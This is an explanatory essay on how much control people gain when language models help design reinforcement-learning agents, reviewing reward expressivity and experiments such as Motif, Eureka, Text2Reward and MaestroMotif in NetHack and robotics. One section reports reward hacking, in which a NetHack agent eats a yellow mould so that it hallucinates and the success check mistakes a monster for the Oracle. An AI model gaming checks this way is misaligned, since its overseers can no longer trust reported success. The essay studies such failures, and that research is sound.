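*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines this loss for hierarchies in general as the difference in value between the optimal policy and the best policy that the hierarchy's top level can represent. This is a producibility gap, so better instructions can't close it. A short list of skills may still make the steerability gap smaller, much as fewer seeds did for images, since a user who says "go to the east exit" is unlikely to get anything else. The choice of skills therefore affects how much each gap contributes to the total shortfall, and designers can't judge that choice without knowing what users will ask for.

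### What a reward cannot express

A designer who trains an agent by reinforcement learning also has to express the wanted behaviour as a reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether this is always possible with Markov rewards, the standard kind, which depend only on the current step. They let the designer specify a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. They proved that each of these three types includes tasks that no Markov reward can capture.

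One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. Imagine a robot that passes two doors on its rounds and must lock exactly one of them. Its state records only which door it is facing. Two policies are acceptable: lock the first door and leave the second open, or the reverse. Suppose a reward makes both optimal. Then locking the first door and leaving it open must both be best choices, because each is what one of the optimal policies does. The same holds at the second door, so locking both doors is also optimal, and so is locking neither. For a similar reason, a reward can't capture "always move in the same direction" in a grid where any direction will do.

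Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no reward that captured them. Sets of very dissimilar policies were the hardest to express. The researchers also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward if one exists and otherwise reports failure, but it requires full knowledge of a finite environment, which designers don't have for NetHack or a kitchen. Even when a task can be expressed in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them.

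If any one acceptable behaviour will do, this restricts a designer less in practice than it may seem. The robot's owner can reward locking the first door and leaving the second open. But she can't accept both solutions, rule out everything else and leave the choice to the robot. She could remove this restriction by adding memory to the state, so that it records whether the robot has locked the first door.

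Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can capture. They start from preferences over histories, including gambles between histories, instead of over policies. Four of their five conditions are the classical axioms of rational choice. The preferences must rank every pair of options (indifference is allowed), must not run in circles, must not change when both options are mixed with the same third one, and must have break-even points between better and worse gambles. These four are enough to give every history h a numerical utility u(h). The fifth condition concerns time. How strongly someone prefers one future to another may not depend on the step that came before, except through a discount factor. Under all five conditions, and only then, the utility of a step t followed by a history h takes the form

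u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

which is a Markov reward with a discount that can vary from step to step. "Always move in the same direction" violates the fifth condition, because whether going left is better depends on whether the last move was to the left. If a designer drops that condition, some reward still exists, but it has to take the entire history into account, which may be too much for an agent to remember or learn from.

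The other conditions can fail too. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that encoding a goal as a reward means giving up incomparable aims, so a designer has to rank a robot's courtesy against its speed even if they don't want to. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives the conditions for three classes of task that matter in practice: tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does, such as always being able to return to the start.

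The Markov limit affects the choice between methods for designers who use language models. A reward function learned from a model's judgements of single situations is subject to the limit. If the model writes code instead, the program can keep a counter or store the last turn, so the limit no longer applies. A person describing the behaviour in words may not notice whether a Markov reward can express it.

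### How much a language model adds

The original question was how much control people gain by using a language model to design an agent. The definition that follows is a proposal made here, on the basis of Vafa and colleagues' framework, and not an established measure. Take many intentions i that people might have. For each, let V₁(i, H) be the expected value of the agent's behaviour when a person with that intention has worked for H hours with the language model, and let V₀(i, H) be the same without it. The added controllability is

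A(H) = average over i of [V₁(i, H) − V₀(i, H)]

The people in both groups should have similar skills, and their agents should have the same training budget. Values need a common scale, for instance from 0 for an agent that does nothing to 100 for one that fulfils the wish as well as anyone can imagine. The hours must include time spent checking and correcting the model's work, because leaving it out would favour the model.

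Since the ideal is the same in both cases, A(H) equals the reduction in the producibility gap plus the reduction in the steerability gap. A study should report the two reductions separately, because a language model might raise attained value by making agents stronger at everything or by getting more of what people meant into the agent, and only the latter supports the authority argument. The size of the gain will also depend on H. Someone with one afternoon and no language model will hardly get a NetHack agent to work at all, while a team of expert programmers with several months might gain little from using a language model. Setting H to a minute covers the case described by the advocate of autonomy, in which the user types a single sentence.

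An invented example shows how capability and controllability can move in opposite directions. Designers spend ten hours each building NetHack agents, some with an older language model and some with a newer one. "Best" is the highest value anyone could have achieved with the same tools, and "attained" is the value the designers achieved.

| Request | Older model, best | Older model, attained | Newer model, best | Newer model, attained |
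|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go as deep as possible | 60 | 55 | 95 | 90 |
| Go deep without wearing armour | 50 | 40 | 80 | 10 |
| Go deep without killing anything | 40 | 25 | 65 | 5 |
| Average | 50 | 40 | 80 | 35 |

A benchmark that tested only the request to go deep would show a rise from 55 to 90. The newer tools are more capable on every row, and the average producibility gap falls from 50 to 20. But the agents built with them put on armour and kill monsters regardless of the description, so the steerability gap rises from 10 to 45 and people get less of what they wanted. If designers without any language model attain an average of 30, added controllability has dropped from 10 to 5.

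The conclusion depends on how the requests are weighted. If 90% of users only want to go deep and the rest divide equally between the other requests, the average attained value rises from about 53 to about 82, and most people would call the newer model an improvement, though not those whose unusual requests it ignores.

### What a full measure needs

A test of controllability should cover a wide range of intentions and measure how faithfully the agent carries out each one, what side effects it causes, how consistently it behaves when people reword a request, and how much effort people must put in. Few experiments do all of this.

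Records of user requests are a poor guide to the range of intentions because they mostly contain common requests. Chang and colleagues note that people often ask for text that is more formal and longer, but seldom for text that is more formal and shorter. They therefore sampled goals evenly across four measurable properties: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Llama 3.3-70B had a median error of 0.404 on requests that followed the usual pattern, such as harder to read and more formal, and 0.535 on requests that went against it, such as harder to read and less formal. The equivalent for an agent would be a request to go deep without killing anything. Sampling evenly also has a drawback, because it gives a goal that almost nobody has the same weight as a popular one, so it makes sense to report results both with equal weights and with goals weighted by how common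 they are.

Fidelity and side effects need separate scores. Chang and colleagues treat the original text, the request and the result as points in a space with one axis per property. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change. Side effects are the error at right angles to that direction, divided by the size of the actual change. Suppose a user asks for reading difficulty to rise by 0.5 and formality to stay the same, and the model raises difficulty by 0.3 and formality by 0.4. The miscalibration is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The size of the actual change is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, so the side-effect score is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. On the four-property task, the lowest median side-effect score for any model with single attempts was 0.718. Keeping the closest of four attempts from Llama 3.1-8B gave 0.673.

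A model can easily reduce miscalibration or side effects at the expense of the other. In a simpler task with two properties, Llama 3.1-8B copied the original text unchanged for 13% of the prompts, which avoids side effects by doing nothing. When Chang and colleagues trained it to reduce miscalibration alone, its average side-effect score rose from 0.147 to 0.366. Training it only to avoid side effects made miscalibration worse. Training on the total error cut that error from 0.300 to 0.119 but left side effects slightly higher than before. Anyone evaluating agents must also decide which side effects to look for, because in a long game they could show up anywhere, including in what the hero eats or what happens to a shopkeeper.

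People express the same wish in different ways, and if an agent responds to one phrasing but not another, its user can't tell which will work. For Llama 3.1-8B, adding specific instructions and removing the instruction to change nothing else lowered median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, although the underlying goals were the same. None of the phrasings that Chang and colleagues tried eliminated the side effects. Consistency across phrasings is in some tension with reachability. Bhargava and colleagues found that four odd tokens can turn the least likely output into the most likely one, which suggests that a great deal is reachable, but also that small changes of wording may have large and unwanted effects.

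Effort is the easiest of the five to leave out. Picking the best of 128 rewrites takes little human effort when a program measures the error, but someone choosing by eye would have to read all 128, or watch 128 games to choose an agent. Studies should therefore count the hours people spend describing, checking and correcting, and show how much of the wanted behaviour they had obtained after one, ten and a hundred hours.

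## Experiments in which words are turned into rewards

A designer who can write a reward function in ordinary words has some control over the agent's purpose. How much control they have depends on two stages, either of which can go wrong. A language model has to interpret the description, and then a learning algorithm has to find a policy that collects the resulting reward. Most experiments with such systems measured how well the agents performed, and only a few checked whether the agents did what someone had asked for.

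### From comparisons to a reward

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained NetHack agents on rewards based on a language model's judgements. Their method, also called Motif, relies on the idea that judging is often easier than doing. A model that can't choose the right key to press may still rank finding a staircase above walking into a wall.

To collect situations to judge, the researchers first trained an ordinary agent to maximise the game score and saved recordings of its games. NetHack prints a short message, such as "You kill the newt!", on about 10% to 20% of screens, and the researchers used these messages as captions. They drew 500,000 pairs of observations from the recordings and gave the messages to Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They prompted it to recall information about NetHack, analyse both messages, and choose the one more likely to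 mean progress, or neither. One sentence of the prompt described the style of play the designer wanted.

In one comparison, the first message reported a staircase up and an orcish helmet, and the second was "It's solid stone." Llama 2 chose the first, partly because a staircase might let the hero descend deeper, although this one led up. Motif keeps only the choice, which was sensible despite the faulty reasoning.

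The second step turns the choices into numbers. A small neural network assigns a reward r(o) to each observation o, and the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, converts two rewards into the probability that the first observation wins:

P(o₁ ≻ o₂) = exp(r(o₁)) / [exp(r(o₁)) + exp(r(o₂))]

Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of the following loss over all pairs:

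- −log P(o₁ ≻ o₂) if the language model chose the first
- −log P(o₂ ≻ o₁) if it chose the second
- −½ [log P(o₁ ≻ o₂) + log P(o₂ ≻ o₁)] if it chose neither

Suppose message A is "You find a hidden door", message B is "It's solid stone", and the language model chose A. If both start with a reward of 0, then P(A ≻ B) = 0.5 and the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. Training raises A's reward and lowers B's, each in proportion to 1 − P, which is 0.5 at the start. When the rewards reach 1 for A and −1 for B, P(A ≻ B) is e/(e + 1/e) ≈ 0.88, so 1 − P has fallen to 0.12 and the loss to 0.13. If the language model had chosen B instead, the same rewards would give a loss of 2.13. If it had chosen neither, the loss would be 1.13, and training would move the two rewards back together.

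Only the difference between the rewards matters here, and the choices record which message is better but not by how much. If the language model picks A in 80% of similar comparisons, the difference that minimizes the loss is log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. If it always picks A, a larger difference always lowers the loss, so the final size depends partly on when training stops. Training therefore determines how many gold pieces a fight is worth, and a designer can't specify that number with this method.

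The researchers changed the reward in two ways before giving it to an agent. One was to divide it by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in the current game, so a second hidden door earns an eighth as much as the first. This makes the reward depend on the game's history, which a Markov reward cannot depend on. Without this division, agents kept seeking weapons and armour that their limited set of actions did not let them use.

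The other change was to set every reward below the median to zero, which reduces noise but also limits what a designer can express. The lowest-ranked messages include one about kicking a kitten and one about kicking a little dog, and after the cut-off the agent isn't penalized for either. A description can remove the incentive to do something, but Motif can't reliably penalize what a designer wants to prohibit.

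In the last step, agents trained by reinforcement learning on either the learned reward alone or a weighted sum of the learned reward and the task's own reward. The language model was not used once this training began. Agents that trained only on the learned reward reached a higher game score than agents that trained on the score itself, and agents that trained on both scored higher still.

The learned reward also affected behaviour that nobody had mentioned. The hero starts the game with a pet. An agent that maximises score has reason to kill it, since this earns points and leaves more monsters for the agent to kill. Score-trained agents killed their pet in 99.4% of games, compared with 33.4% for agents with the learned reward, though the latter figure varied widely between training runs. Llama 2 filled this gap in the description roughly as most players would have wanted.

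### Steering with one sentence

Klissarov and colleagues tested whether a designer could redirect the agent by changing the sentence in the prompt that described good play. They trained three new agents this way and compared each with an agent trained using the same prompt without such a sentence.

| Agent | Behaviour to prefer | Behaviour never to prefer | Measured change (95% confidence interval) |
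|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Collector | Collecting gold | Fighting, other ways to score, descending | 106% more gold (64% to 157%) |
| Descender | Going down the dungeon | Fighting, collecting gold | 17% more descents (9% to 26%) |
| Monster Slayer | Fighting | Collecting gold, descending | 150% more kills (140% to 161%) |

All three agents did more of what they were asked to do, two of them much more. This is evidence that words can govern a trained agent's behaviour, though it covers only half of each instruction. The instructions also contained prohibitions, which appear in Klissarov and colleagues' appendix, but the results give one number per agent, for the behaviour it was supposed to increase. A Gold Collector that also killed twice as many monsters would have had the same entry in the table. This is a serious possibility because Motif can't readily penalise anything.

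In their appendix, Klissarov and colleagues list the messages that rose furthest in the ranking under each new prompt, and one of them suggests a side effect. For the Monster Slayer, the list includes the game's request for confirmation before the hero attacks the little dog, its pet. Under the default prompt, messages about harming the pet were among the lowest. The designer had asked for combat without limiting it to enemies, and the reward reflected that wording. The researchers don't report how often the Monster Slayer killed its pet.

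The percentages also measure how far the agent moved from an unsteered one, not how close it came to what the designer wanted. The Descender's 17% could mean that the sentence had little influence, or that the unsteered agent already went down about as far as this kind of training allows. In the first case most of the shortfall would be a steerability gap, and in the second a producibility gap. The NetHack Learning Environment includes a task that rewards gold directly, and training an agent on it would have given some idea of how much gold was attainable.

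Three intentions is also a very small sample, and the researchers wrote all of them. Each asks for something that Motif's default prompt already names as an example of good play. More unusual requests might fail because the reward network reads only the message. A designer who wants the hero never to drop below half health would have trouble expressing this in the reward, because health appears elsewhere on the screen.

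Earlier the same year, *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) had tested a similar idea on an agent that negotiated over how to divide books, hats and balls. After each negotiation, OpenAI's GPT-3 classified the transcript as showing the desired style or not, and this yes-or-no answer was the reward. In a pilot study, ten people from outside the research team each chose a style, such as "polite" or "ambitious". They picked three sample negotiations, marked whether each showed the style, and explained why. The researchers trained one agent on these labels and another on the same labels reversed. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the first agent 3.72 for matching their style and the second 1.56.

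An agent trained on reversed labels is easy to beat, so an agent with no particular style would have been a more informative comparison. Still, this is better evidence of control than Motif's table, because the people who said what they wanted also judged the results, though the setting was much simpler. In separate experiments with four predefined styles, Kwon and colleagues also reported some side effects of the styles. Agents trained to be push-overs reached a deal in every negotiation, competitive agents in 88%, and stubborn agents in 82%.

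### An agent that hallucinated its goal

One NetHack task gives a reward only when the hero finds the Oracle, a character several levels down. Agents that combined this reward with Motif's learned reward succeeded in about 30% of games. No previous method had made meaningful progress on the task without human demonstrations. However, Klissarov and colleagues found that the agents almost never left the first level.

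The agents had learned to pass the task's success check without finding the Oracle. They survived, sometimes for thousands of steps, until a yellow mould appeared. They killed it and ate the corpse, which makes the hero hallucinate and see monsters as other characters. Then they found a monster and did not attack it, even if it attacked them. With luck, the monster eventually looked like the Oracle, and the program that checks for success detected an Oracle next to the hero and marked the task complete.

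Agents with only the task reward never found this trick, and the learned reward alone generally encouraged sensible play. Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, meaning that two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour alone can lead to unwanted behaviour together. The learned reward made the agent good enough at surviving and hunting to reach a flaw in the task reward that a weaker agent would never have met.

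Checking the description is therefore not enough. The designer's sentence had nothing wrong with it, and the success rate didn't reveal the problem, so someone had to watch the agent play to find it. The researchers fixed the problem by changing the success check rather than the description, so that success counted only when the hero was not hallucinating. Agents trained on the corrected task still found the Oracle, though less often. A designer who could change only the description would have had to hope that different wording led the agent away from the trick.

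Klissarov and colleagues later reused Motif's kind of reward in *MaestroMotif*, where they counted reaching the Oracle's level instead of finding the Oracle.

### The same request in other words

Klissarov and colleagues accidentally steered the agent away from this hack while testing how much wording matters. They wrote a second prompt with nearly the same meaning as the first. It replaced "descriptions" with "messages", asked Llama 2 to comment on its uncertainty, and asked which message showed "improvement" rather than "progress". With this prompt and the original, hackable task, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle.

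The second agent's outcome was better, but it wasn't following a clearer instruction, since neither prompt mentions the Oracle or hallucination. Small differences in wording changed some of Llama 2's choices, which changed the reward, and reinforcement learning amplified the change into a different way of playing. This limits a designer's control, because a designer could not have predicted from the two prompts which one would produce the cheat.

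On the ordinary score task, the two prompts led to similar scores. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that wording matters less when many kinds of behaviour count as success. The agents may still have played differently, and two wordings are too few to estimate how often a paraphrase changes the outcome. A proper test would train agents on perhaps ten paraphrases of each request and compare the differences in their behaviour with the ordinary variation between training runs.

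Kwon and colleagues found more stability at an earlier step, the labelling of behaviour. For the stubborn negotiator, they replaced the keyword with synonyms and varied the sample negotiations and the explanations. Every version still labelled behaviour more accurately than a conventional classifier trained on the same examples, and the quality of the explanation made the most difference. They measured the accuracy of the labels, however, and Motif's result suggests that labels can look reasonable under two wordings while the trained agents behave very differently.

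### Letting the model write the formula

A designer who wants to see what the agent will pursue may prefer a reward written as a program. Reinforcement learning researchers could use help writing these programs. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were suboptimal.

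Their system automates the trial and error. It gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that defines what the agent observes. In each round, GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions, and the system trains an agent on each one that runs. A separate fitness function, which people have written beforehand, scores the agents. GPT-4 then receives the best candidate and a record of how each term of its reward and its fitness score changed during training. If a term hardly changed, for example, GPT-4 can rescale or replace it. With five rounds in each of five independent searches, the system can try up to 400 reward functions for a single task.

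On 24 of 29 simulated robot tasks, rewards from Eureka matched or beat those of the experts who had designed the tasks. When Ma and colleagues removed the detailed training report and left only the fitness score, performance fell by an average of 28.6% across nine tasks.

These numbers measure capability more than control, because the fitness function already defined exactly what the person wanted. Eureka supplied a reward that an agent could learn from. The experiment doesn't test whether GPT-4 understood an incomplete description, because the search could discard any interpretation that scored badly.

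*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) relied more on the description. The system gives GPT-4 the goal and a compact summary of the environment, written by an expert in the style of Python code. GPT-4 writes a reward function, the system runs it to catch programming errors, and training begins without a search over alternative reward functions. On 13 of 17 tasks in which a robot handles objects, the resulting agents learned about as well and as fast as, or better than, agents trained with expert-written rewards. The system also taught simulated robots six movements, including a backflip. The researchers judged the videos themselves and reported success rates of 94% to 100%.

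### Corrections from people

Both groups also let a person watch the trained agent and ask for changes. These tests are more informative about control than the main results.

Xie and colleagues describe two kinds of correction. In one test, a robot arm had to stack one cube on another, and some of the first reward functions led to no success. After two rounds of comments on what was going wrong, the success rate rose from zero to almost 100% when GPT-4 had started from an example reward for a similar task. Without such an example, the comments helped less. The goal stayed the same, so this feedback made the agent more capable. In the other test, the instruction was for a four-legged robot to lie down, and it lay on its back. The person wrote that the torso should be the other way up, GPT-4 revised the reward, and the next agent lay down correctly. The first agent had followed the instruction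 as written, and the feedback added a requirement that was missing from it.

The researchers gave all the feedback themselves. They saw only a video and a learning curve, so in principle anyone could do it, but unlike a newcomer, they knew how rewards work and what kind of comment was likely to help.

Ma and colleagues wanted a humanoid robot to run naturally, a goal that is hard to write as a fitness function. GPT-4 wrote one reward per round, and a person's comments replaced the automatic training report. One version ran in a crouch, which the person compared to a duck's walk. The next version hopped on one foot. When GPT-4 revised the reward to stop the hopping, it dropped the penalty for crouching, and the person had to ask for it back. That last comment was about the code, so watching videos had not been enough.

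Twenty students who had not worked on the project then compared a video of the final robot with one of the fastest robot Eureka had produced by itself. A large majority preferred the robot that a person had corrected, although it ran more slowly. This is the kind of evidence that would support the authority argument, because the agent changed to suit the person's wishes even though this made it worse by the usual measure. However, it concerns only one behaviour, and the students chose the video they liked better without judging how faithfully the robot followed the instructions.

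The humanoid's reward also shows that readable code can mislead. In the revision meant to stop the humanoid hopping, GPT-4 added a term labelled as a penalty for not using both legs equally. The formula adds two joint readings and penalises the distance of their sum from 1. Readings of 1 and 0 are unequal but incur no penalty, while two readings of 0 are equal but incur a penalty of 1. A designer who read only the labels would have wrongly believed that the reward penalised unequal use of the legs. Ma and colleagues are right that their generated rewards are tidier than some of the human ones, which contain many disabled lines from earlier attempts. But tidy code can still be wrong, and someone has to work through the arithmetic to check it.

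These methods also take time and computing power. A single Eureka search took up to a day on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors. Even when GPT-4 writes just one reward per round, the person must wait for a new agent to train to see whether a comment had the intended effect. Revising a reward in Motif requires having the language model judge the 500,000 pairs again and then training a new agent.

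### Judging compared with acting

A language model can also choose the actions itself, without a reward. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, by Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), compares the two approaches in four settings: difficult web tasks, the word game Wordle, NetHack, and robot arm tasks. To choose actions, they used OpenAI's GPT-4o with worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and rounds of self-criticism. To produce rewards, they had smaller open models compare pairs of observations, as in Motif, and then trained an agent on those rewards by reinforcement learning.

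The two approaches did equally well on the web tasks, where an action is something like clicking a named button. In the other three settings, agents with learned rewards did much better. This seems to be partly because the language models couldn't predict the results of actions. When Klissarov and colleagues asked them to predict the next observation, they were correct 65% of the time on the web tasks, 28% in Wordle and never in NetHack. Judging whether one situation is better than another depends much less on this ability, and an agent trained with reinforcement learning can learn by trial and error which actions lead to better situations.

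The comparison favours rewards because the agents trained on them practised extensively in the environment, while GPT-4o had no practice. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, and GPT-6 Astra's NetHack win shows that a much stronger model can act successfully when it writes its own helper programs. The result gave designers in 2024 good reason to use models as judges, but it doesn't show that judging will remain the better use of a model.

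The same experiments compared ways of getting a reward from a model. Pairwise comparison was the only one that worked in all four settings. Asking for a score from 0 to 5 worked nearly as well on the web tasks but much less well in NetHack. How well reward code worked depended heavily on what else the model received. The following success rates are for the robot arm tasks.

| Reward from | Extra help | Success rate |
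|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o writing code, from camera images | None | 0% |
| GPT-4o writing code, from camera images | Expert demonstrations | 79% |
| GPT-4o writing code, from the robot's own sensor readings | None | 5% |
| GPT-4o writing code, from the robot's own sensor readings | Background knowledge of the environment's functions | 76% |
| Llama 3 70B writing code, from the robot's own sensor readings | Background knowledge of the environment's functions | 10% |
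| PaliGemma, a small vision model, comparing pairs of images | None | 72% |

Eureka and Text2Reward both give the language model a description of the environment, through source code or an expert's summary. A designer with a well-documented simulator can therefore get a reward that people can inspect, but one with only a camera may have to rely on a neural network to score what the agent does.

When Klissarov and colleagues swapped the meanings of the colours in Wordle, the model's preferences bore little relation to good play until the prompt included hints about the new rules. A designer who wants something different from what a model has usually read about may also have to explain the difference in the prompt.

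They also tried replacing Motif's count of repeated messages with an instruction to prefer varied behaviour. This worked when the model compared sequences of observations from the agent's current play, but performance collapsed when the model had made its comparisons in advance from old recordings. As an agent learns, it gets into situations that the recordings don't contain, and a reward fitted to the recordings may be a poor guide there. So although the designer's description hasn't changed, it may no longer reward what the designer had in mind.

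### Newer work on feedback and subtasks

Eureka's loop of training, reporting and rewriting has since been used for more than rewards. ADIAS, the 2026 system that revises agents over ten rounds, similarly feeds records of failure back to a model, but lets the model rewrite other components of the agent. As more of this feedback comes from training runs, a person has fewer chances to notice that the agent is pursuing the wrong thing. For example, an automatic report on the Oracle task would have shown a rising success rate despite this problem.

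People still need to check how agents behave, even when the models are stronger. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 cases in which AI systems surprised their makers, including the hallucinating NetHack agent. They argue that newer models can make the exploitation of flawed objectives worse, because more capable systems have more ways to exploit them. They recommend narrower objectives, rigorous checks and human judgement of the results.

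*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) argues that earlier reward code is complex because systems such as Eureka and Text2Reward write one function for an entire task. Such functions need either many rounds of search or human feedback. The paper instead proposes that a language model split the task into short subtasks and write a simpler reward for each.

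This could help with control as well as learning. With separate rewards for the humanoid's posture and footwork, GPT-4 might have fixed the hopping without losing the penalty for crouching. But some requests apply to a whole run. If a user asked an agent never to wear armour, the reward for every subtask would have to include that request.

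## Experiments in which people describe skills and a model combines them

In *MaestroMotif*, people choose how to split a task into skills. A designer describes a handful of skills in words, and language models and reinforcement learning turn the descriptions into working policies. Later, a language model writes short programs that combine those policies as a user requests. Klissarov and colleagues call the first half of this process AI-assisted skill design. They released the work in December 2024 and presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Motif and Eureka needed a new training run for every new request, whereas here one set of trained skills has to serve many, which makes MaestroMotif a better test of how much control people gain.

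### From descriptions to trained skills

Klissarov and colleagues played the part of the designers themselves. They chose five skills for the early part of NetHack:

- The Discoverer explores the current level, fights monsters and collects items, but doesn't use the stairs.
- The Descender looks for a staircase and goes down.
- The Ascender looks for a staircase and goes up.
- The Merchant finds shopkeepers and trades with them.
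- The Worshipper finds altars, where the hero can learn whether an item is cursed.

The first of four phases turns each description into a reward. Llama 3.1 70B compares pairs of recorded situations and picks the one that fits the description better, and a reward network learns from these choices, as in Motif. The recordings come from trained agents and human players. Motif had given the language model only the game's messages, but in early trials these were not enough to tell one skill from another. The researchers therefore added the hero's dungeon level and experience level, and how both had changed over the previous 100 steps. Without the dungeon level, for example, the model could hardly judge whether the hero was making progress downwards.

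Several descriptions include prohibitions. The Merchant should not steal, the Discoverer should not drop what it finds, and the prompt for every skill adds that the hero must never anger its god. But as in Motif, the researchers set low rewards to zero. They kept only the top 15% for most skills and the top 5% for the Discoverer, so a prohibition can keep theft from being rewarded but can't reliably penalize it.

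In the second phase, the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, writes Python code for when each skill may start and when it must stop. Only the Merchant and the Worshipper have a start condition, which the code checks by looking for a shopkeeper or an altar among the map symbols around the hero. Whenever one of these conditions becomes true, the running skill must stop. In their later overview, Klissarov and colleagues suggest that writing these rules as code was simpler and took fewer resources than collecting more judgements from a model.

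The third phase produces a policy over skills for use during training. The designers asked for a program that fully explores each of the first few levels, descends to a maximum depth and then comes back up, and switches to the Merchant or the Worshipper when it can. The program matters because a skill learns only from the situations in which it runs. If the Merchant always started far from any shop, it would have to learn to explore as well as trade.

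To check the program, the language model writes a small simulation of the game, runs the program in it for 20 turns, and reads the resulting list of skills and dungeon levels. If the list doesn't match the strategy, the model revises the program, up to three times.

In the fourth phase, a single neural network learns all five skills through reinforcement learning. An extra input indicates which skill is active. The network collects only that skill's reward and never receives the game's score. In the published code, Klissarov and colleagues set this training to four billion steps.

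The researchers also had to alter the game. An agent in their setup could choose to eat but could not then select most of the items it was carrying, so they added a command that makes the hero eat or drink an item at random. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* (2026) argues that restrictions on what agents can observe and do put much of NetHack's complexity out of their reach. Such restrictions also limit a designer's control, because an agent can't follow even a careful description of how to choose safe food if its only command for eating that food picks an item at random.

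### From a request to a program

After training, a user states a task and the larger Llama model writes a new policy over skills for it, without changing the trained network. Klissarov and colleagues report that generating a program takes about 9,000 tokens and less than a minute, and costs a few cents at the prices they give.

In Discovery Hunger, one of their test requests, the user wants the hero to reach the Delphi, the level where the Oracle lives, but only after finding the Gnomish Mines, getting hungry there and eating something. The Mines are a side branch of the dungeon, reached by a second staircase on one of levels 2 to 4. The Delphi is on one of levels 5 to 9 of the main branch.

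In addition to that sentence, the researchers explained in the prompt how the two branches connect and pointed to existing functions for travelling between them. They also told the model to find food by running the Discoverer in the Mines and then hurry to the Oracle's level without exploring further. Because people supplied part of the plan, the result doesn't show how well the model would have done for a user who typed only the request.

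The program that the model wrote has this structure, with the wording simplified:

```
each time a skill stops:
    if explored_mines is false:
        if the hero is in the Mines:
            set explored_mines to true
            run Discoverer
        else:
            run the skill that leads towards the Mines
    else if eaten_food is false:
        set eaten_food to true
        run Discoverer
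    else if the hero is outside the main branch:
        run the skill that leads back to it
    else if the hero is above level 9:
        run Descender
    else:
        run Discoverer
```

If the entrance to the Mines is on level 3, the program runs the Descender to reach level 2, the Discoverer to explore it, and the Descender again to reach level 3. It then runs the Descender once more, which may take either of the level's two staircases down. If the hero arrives on level 4 of the main branch, the program runs the Ascender and tries again. If the hero arrives in the Mines, the program runs the Discoverer, and the hero fights, gathers items and, if all goes well, eats when hungry. The hero then climbs back to the main branch and heads for level 9, passing through the Delphi on the way, whichever level it is on.

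Klissarov and colleagues show screenshots of a game in which all this happened, but the program they print doesn't quite express the request. It sets the variable for having eaten to true just before it runs the Discoverer for the second time, without checking whether the hero is hungry or has eaten. Followed literally, the program would send the hero out of the Mines after two runs of the Discoverer, even if the hero hadn't eaten. The researchers had asked the model in the prompt to leave such updates to the environment. In a later step, the model writes more code that reads these variables from the game, and if that code refreshes them constantly, the mistake does no harm. The model's own test would be unlikely to reveal the mistake, because the model also wrote the simulated game and could have had the hero eat on schedule. The researchers concede that the test isn't foolproof and suggest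 giving the model records of real play instead.

The functions for travelling have a smaller mismatch. On the way to the Mines, the program hands control to the Merchant or the Worshipper if the hero comes near a shopkeeper or an altar. The user never asked for trade, but the detour is left over from the strategy the designers chose for training. The user would find out about it only by reading the code or watching the hero stop to sell something.

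Both problems are easy to correct in a program. Someone who knows a little Python could add a check for hunger or delete the detour, and the agent would behave differently in its next game without any training. This gives people more control than a system like Motif does, but not over the trained skills. If the Discoverer, whose description doesn't mention food, ate at the wrong moment, rewording the user's request wouldn't help.

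Using the published version of the system also takes more than typing a sentence. Klissarov and colleagues instruct anyone who wants a new policy over skills to run one script that generates the code, run another that merges it with the start and stop rules, and put the result in the right folder. These steps are normal for research software, but the user the researchers describe would have to be comfortable with them.

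### How well the agents did

The tests cover three kinds of task. In the navigation tasks, the hero has to reach the Mines, the Delphi, or Minetown, a settlement deeper in the Mines. The interaction tasks measure how many items the hero trades, gets a price for, or identifies as cursed, blessed or neither. The composite tasks combine several goals, and there are two besides Discovery Hunger. In Golden Exit, the hero has to move between the first three levels until it has 20 gold pieces and 25 kills, then try to quit the game. In Level Up & Sell, it has to stay on the first level until it reaches experience level 4, then sell something to a shopkeeper and survive another 300 steps.

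Klissarov and colleagues averaged MaestroMotif's results over nine runs, pairing each of three trainings of the skills with each of three generations of the programs. They compared it with four alternatives. In one, Llama chose every action. Two others trained a separate agent for each task. One of these used a reward from Motif, and the other based the reward on how similar the task description was to what was happening in the game. The last alternative trained an agent on the true task reward plus the game score, information that the other methods didn't have.

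| Task | MaestroMotif | Motif, trained per task | Text similarity, trained per task | Task reward and score | Llama choosing actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Delphi | 29% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Items traded (average) | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Items priced (average) | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Items checked for curses (average) | 1.60 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
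| Golden Exit | 24.8% | 0% | 0% | not reported | 0% |
| Level Up & Sell | 7.1% | 0% | 0% | not reported | 0% |
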